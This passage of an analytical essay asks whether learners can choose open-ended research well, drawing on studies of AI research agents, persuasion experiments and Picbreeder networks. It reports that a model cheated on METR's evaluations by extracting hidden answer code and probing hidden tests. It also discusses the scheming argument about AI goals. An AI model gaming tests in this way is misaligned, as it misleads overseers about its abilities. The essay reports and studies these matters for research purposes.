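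| Papers read | Bits to describe paper 30 | Bits to describe paper 40 | Bits to describe paper 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
| 20 | 500 | 600 | 700 |

The numbers increase along each row because later papers are more surprising, and they decrease down each column because reading earlier papers makes later ones less surprising. A television that shows random noise fails the test for novelty once the viewer has learned that every pattern is equally likely. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary channels stays surprising but fails the test for learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

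By this definition, the Go program AlphaGo was open-ended for human experts during its training, because its play kept surprising them and they improved by studying it. It would not be open-ended for an observer who already knew perfect play. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended for anyone who can model that collection. They allow that a model might escape this limit by combining ideas in its context and testing them against an outside measure of validity. The systems that solved Erdős problems did roughly this with a proof checker.

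If a 200-bit program produces the whole series, an observer using Solomonoff induction has a total loss of at most 200 bits, so no single item can be more surprising than that. If the surprises keep growing without limit, either the source has no short program or the observer lacks the computing power to use it. Human chess players, for example, lack the computing power to work out everything that follows from the rules.

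The definition requires the products to be novel and learnable, but not true or useful, so a long-running soap opera could meet it. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing how to measure the error. An open-ended system therefore still needs a standard of success from outside the definition.

### Choosing a research project

A battery laboratory that can run only one two-year project at a time must choose which project to run. If its five premises held, the simplicity argument would explain how a learner could make this choice well.

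An open-ended problem may have no single right answer for the learner to find. A cheaper battery, a safer battery and a better theory of why batteries age are all worth having, and chemistry alone can't determine which is most valuable. Even if a laboratory settles on safety, the best project depends on who works there, which instruments are free, what rival laboratories are about to publish, and how materials that nobody has made yet will behave. The advice "Pick an important problem that others neglect" is short, but it omits most of the information the laboratory needs to choose a project.

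An experienced chemist can still use that advice, because years of reading and failed experiments fill in the missing details. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, the chemist's background information shortens a long description. A language model has read far more papers than any chemist, but Hughes and colleagues point out that people seldom fully record how ideas develop, so the model may lack the language in which good choices are easy to describe.

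Outcomes are also scarce, since a 40-year career has room for only 20 two-year projects. Even the best rule for choosing projects would sometimes be wrong, so we need the form of the Occam bound that allows mistakes. For a 200-bit rule, that bound requires about 7,200 outcomes, or 360 careers' worth, to bring the gap between past and future error down to 10 percentage points. Pooling records from many laboratories would help, but those records don't show how the rejected projects would have gone.

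The bound also assumes that all outcomes come from one unchanging source, but research changes its own conditions. Once a laboratory answers a question, it is no longer worth choosing, and a new instrument can make a hopeless project easy. If the best rule has a 10% chance of changing each year, the chance that it stays the same for 20 years is 12%.

Ebtekar and colleagues note that scientists who can't write down all their expectations in advance can still propose hypotheses one at a time and test them. This describes laboratory work well, but it doesn't explain where good hypotheses come from.

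More computation may not help find a good project either, because the steps towards a discovery often don't resemble it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of POET, a program that evolves simulated terrains along with agents that learn to cross them. POET regularly moves agents from one terrain to another, and some eventually cross terrains that agents couldn't master by training on them directly. A laboratory with two-year projects can't try thousands of such detours, as a computer can.

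The last premise requires a fixed and correct standard of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These reviewers were judging finished papers, whereas a laboratory has to judge a project before it starts. Averaging over more reviewers would remove random disagreement, but it wouldn't settle whether a safe battery matters more than a cheap one.

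Some of these obstacles would shrink with more data or computation:

| Obstacle | Would more data help? | Would more computation help? |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed goal | no | no |
| A long, messy rule | yes, if conditions are stable | yes, by allowing a larger model |
| Few and slow outcomes | yes, but each takes years to collect | yes, where a simulation can replace an experiment |
| Changing conditions | only if the data are recent | only if the changes follow a pattern |
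| No signs of progress | yes, if the data include intermediate results | yes, by allowing more detours |
| A disputed standard | only to measure the disagreement | no |

An accurate simulation of how batteries age would probably help the laboratory most, because it could produce overnight the results that otherwise take two years. Someone would still have to choose between safety and cost.

### AI agents with real research questions

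Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on questions of this kind. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

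They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detection paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and produced complete papers. People had to fix only one bug in the agent software. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

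The agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable too, and resembled those the human authors had started with. The agents went wrong when they had to decide how much effort an idea deserved. In the persona project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. In the detection project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on weak evidence, and then argued that no such detector could exist, with 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

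This pattern fits the analysis of the premises. A crashed program produces an error message within seconds, but an agent that drops a good idea too early may get no sign of the mistake in six days. However, the agents also broke the conference's nine-page limit, which is a clear rule. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of their instructions over a long project, so part of the failure may have nothing to do with open-endedness.

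A repeat of the detection project used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software. This agent found more realistic data, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and again ran experiments too small to settle the question. The similar result makes a fault in one system a less likely cause of the failures.

Two research questions are still a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already spent months on their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. The core research team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which the team did not test.

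OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows agents at the company carrying out research more than choosing what to research. It announces that OpenAI has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

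These figures are hard to interpret. An agent might have succeeded without the intervention. Planning may also matter more than its share of the text suggests, since deciding to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and it left out those with uncertain outcomes. Open-ended tasks probably have uncertain outcomes more often, so the reported success rates may be poor evidence of how agents perform on them.

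### When the score misses the point

A task can have a fixed goal and an automatic test and still lack a correct standard of success. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its trial submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

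| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

Estimates from the same runs therefore differ by a factor of more than 20. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these numbers robust. It also relied on other evidence, including test scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also rates the model below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

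The designers of these tasks wanted working software but could measure only whether a submission passed the tests. If the answer is in a hidden file, finding and copying it is a shorter procedure than solving the problem, and it also passes the tests. A stronger preference for short procedures would then make cheating more likely. METR does not attribute the cheating to such a preference, and says that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

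A vague standard doesn't always lead to cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cases in which their agents hid or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. The agents mostly gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But some collaborators thought settling early for a negative result was similar to cheating, because it produced the paper the agents were told to write but didn't answer the question.

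### The same picture from two networks

A network can also meet its training objective perfectly and still be poorly prepared for new tasks. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each visitor saw 15 images and picked favourites, and the program produced variations on them. Visitors had no set target, so someone who started with an egg could go on to a teapot if one appeared.

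A small network produced each image by taking the position of a point and its distance from the centre as inputs and giving the colour at that point as output. The researchers trained a network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce one of the images, a skull, by gradient descent. Its picture was practically identical to the original.

The networks were very different internally. The bred network represented the skull's left–right symmetry from its early layers onwards, so both sides came mostly from the same computation. Changing a single weight could open the mouth wider and leave the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing any single weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, in which the network computes one idea in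 several disconnected places and mixes it with unrelated ideas.

A program that draws half a face and mirrors it is shorter than one that draws each half separately. The trained network apparently did not find the shorter program, which is evidence against the claim that gradient descent reliably finds the simplest solution. But this is a toy example from a position paper, and people had selected the bred images over many generations. The training data also covered the whole picture, so the network lost no accuracy by ignoring the symmetry.

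The symmetry would matter if someone wanted to generate a new skull. Kumar and colleagues argue that creative work extends existing regularities, as the iPhone extended those of phones and computers, and that a network with a fractured representation of an idea can't extend it far. They expect the damage to be worst at the edges of human knowledge, where there are few examples to learn from. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that tests largely miss this disorder if they use only data like those the network has already seen. Two networks can give the same outputs on all such data but respond differently when part of the process that generates the data changes.

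The evidence from language models is thinner. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but it gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests it used different methods for different objects. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, although Kumar and colleagues point out that the internal disorder could remain. Even if it does, GPT-6 Astra has settled open Erdős problems, at least with a proof checker to reject its errors. Nobody has shown how much the disorder would impair work done without a checker.

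### Feedback without formal rules

A defender of the argument can point out that networks recognize faces and translate novels, although nobody has written down complete rules for either. Learning may depend on plentiful feedback rather than formal rules. People have labelled millions of photographs and translated millions of sentences, so a network has many right answers to learn from. The hidden parities, by contrast, have formal rules, but networks struggle to learn large ones because partly correct guesses get no useful feedback.

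Persuasion is a harder test because even experts disagree about what works. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In another experiment, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and an AI system raised 14.7 pence more per person for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

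However, the AI systems won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had received extra coaching. Matching them is impressive in a field without formal rules, but less so than the headline result suggests.

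The experiments don't show that feedback produced this skill either. The researchers had told the AI systems to rely on providing information, which had worked best in earlier studies. The coached debaters did get feedback. They could see how far each of their past conversations had moved someone's opinion and what the AI would have written instead. Their average effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance, but they had practised in only about 25 conversations, far fewer than a network would use.

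The reply is right that a network can learn a domain without formal rules. But persuasion in these experiments was not open-ended, because the researchers set the goal and measured success numerically after a median of 14 minutes. There is no such measure for choosing a research project. The reply also weakens the simplicity argument, because a network that learns translation from millions of examples may have learned a long, messy rule.

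Even quick feedback can measure the wrong thing. The number of factual claims in a persuasive conversation predicted the change in people's opinions better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A system trained on the immediate change in opinion would therefore learn to produce an effect that mostly fades, and the training would do little to reward accuracy.

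### Checkable parts and learned judges

Another reply is that people could split open-ended work into parts that a program can check. This clearly works for some parts. For example, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote working code and a single script that reproduced all their results. But a paper can fail to answer its question even if every experiment in it is correct.

Suppose a project has 20 parts and checks make each one 99% reliable. All 20 then succeed 82% of the time. If the plan that connects them has only a 10% chance of being worthwhile, the project succeeds about 8% of the time. Checking the parts would still be valuable if it saved enough resources for the laboratory to try many plans. With 22 independent plans, the chance that at least one is worthwhile is 90%, but the laboratory would need a judge to recognize a worthwhile plan among the others.

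The judge could be a model that has learned to grade research. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to several AI reviewers. One reviewer, a separate copy of the model that was given only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. Its criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. This is encouraging because a reliable automatic judge could supply the feedback for reinforcement learning, as a proof checker does in mathematics.

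But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally reliable. The reviews also listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Another reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight. If the tools disagree, choosing which to trust requires the judgment they were supposed to replace.

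A learned judge also needs examples. By the Occam bound, a judge that takes 2,000 bits to describe needs about 70,000 graded papers to narrow the gap between its training error and true error to 10 percentage points. Conferences could plausibly supply that many reviews, but the judge would then learn what reviewers say about papers. To learn how valuable research turns out to be, it would need records of lasting value, which are as scarce for the judge as they were for the laboratory.

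Training against the judge makes this difference more serious. If human graders are more impressed by many claims than by accurate ones, as in the persuasion experiments, a judge trained on their grades would probably have the same weakness. A system that produces thousands of papers and keeps the highest-scoring ones will then tend to select papers that exploit this weakness. Asking ten similar judges would reduce random errors but not a mistake they all share. Learned judges seem most promising where people can regularly compare their verdicts with later results, which is difficult when outcomes are slow.

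### The simplest goal that fits the feedback

The simplicity argument also appears in a debate about what goals AI systems will have, where a "goal" is whatever a system's behaviour consistently works towards. Training feedback usually fits more than one goal. For example, an assistant that tries to help its users behaves the same as one that tries to get high ratings, as long as helpful answers get the highest ratings.

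Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* considers a more worrying case, in which a system behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Many goals could motivate such behaviour, so the simplest of them might be simpler than the intended goal, and a bias towards simplicity might favour it. Carlsmith suspects the difference in simplicity would be small, because a capable model already has a concept of what its trainers want, and adopting the intended goal might only require a pointer to that concept. If the model has a million concepts, a pointer to one takes about 20 bits.

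Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize arguments of this kind in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that counting the goals that would lead to scheming is like counting the functions that fit the training data. Far more of those functions fail on new inputs than succeed, yet trained networks often generalize well. They also doubt that a network stores its goal in a separate place where training could swap one goal for another. If a goal is only a summary of how a network behaves, we can learn little from its length in English about which behaviour training will produce.

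This is a strong objection to arguments that rely on counting alone. It doesn't show that the network will learn the intended goal, because that depends on the network's bias and the feedback. If raters reward answers for making many claims, whether or not the claims are accurate, "make many claims" fits their ratings better than "tell the truth", and more ratings of the same kind would not correct the mistake.
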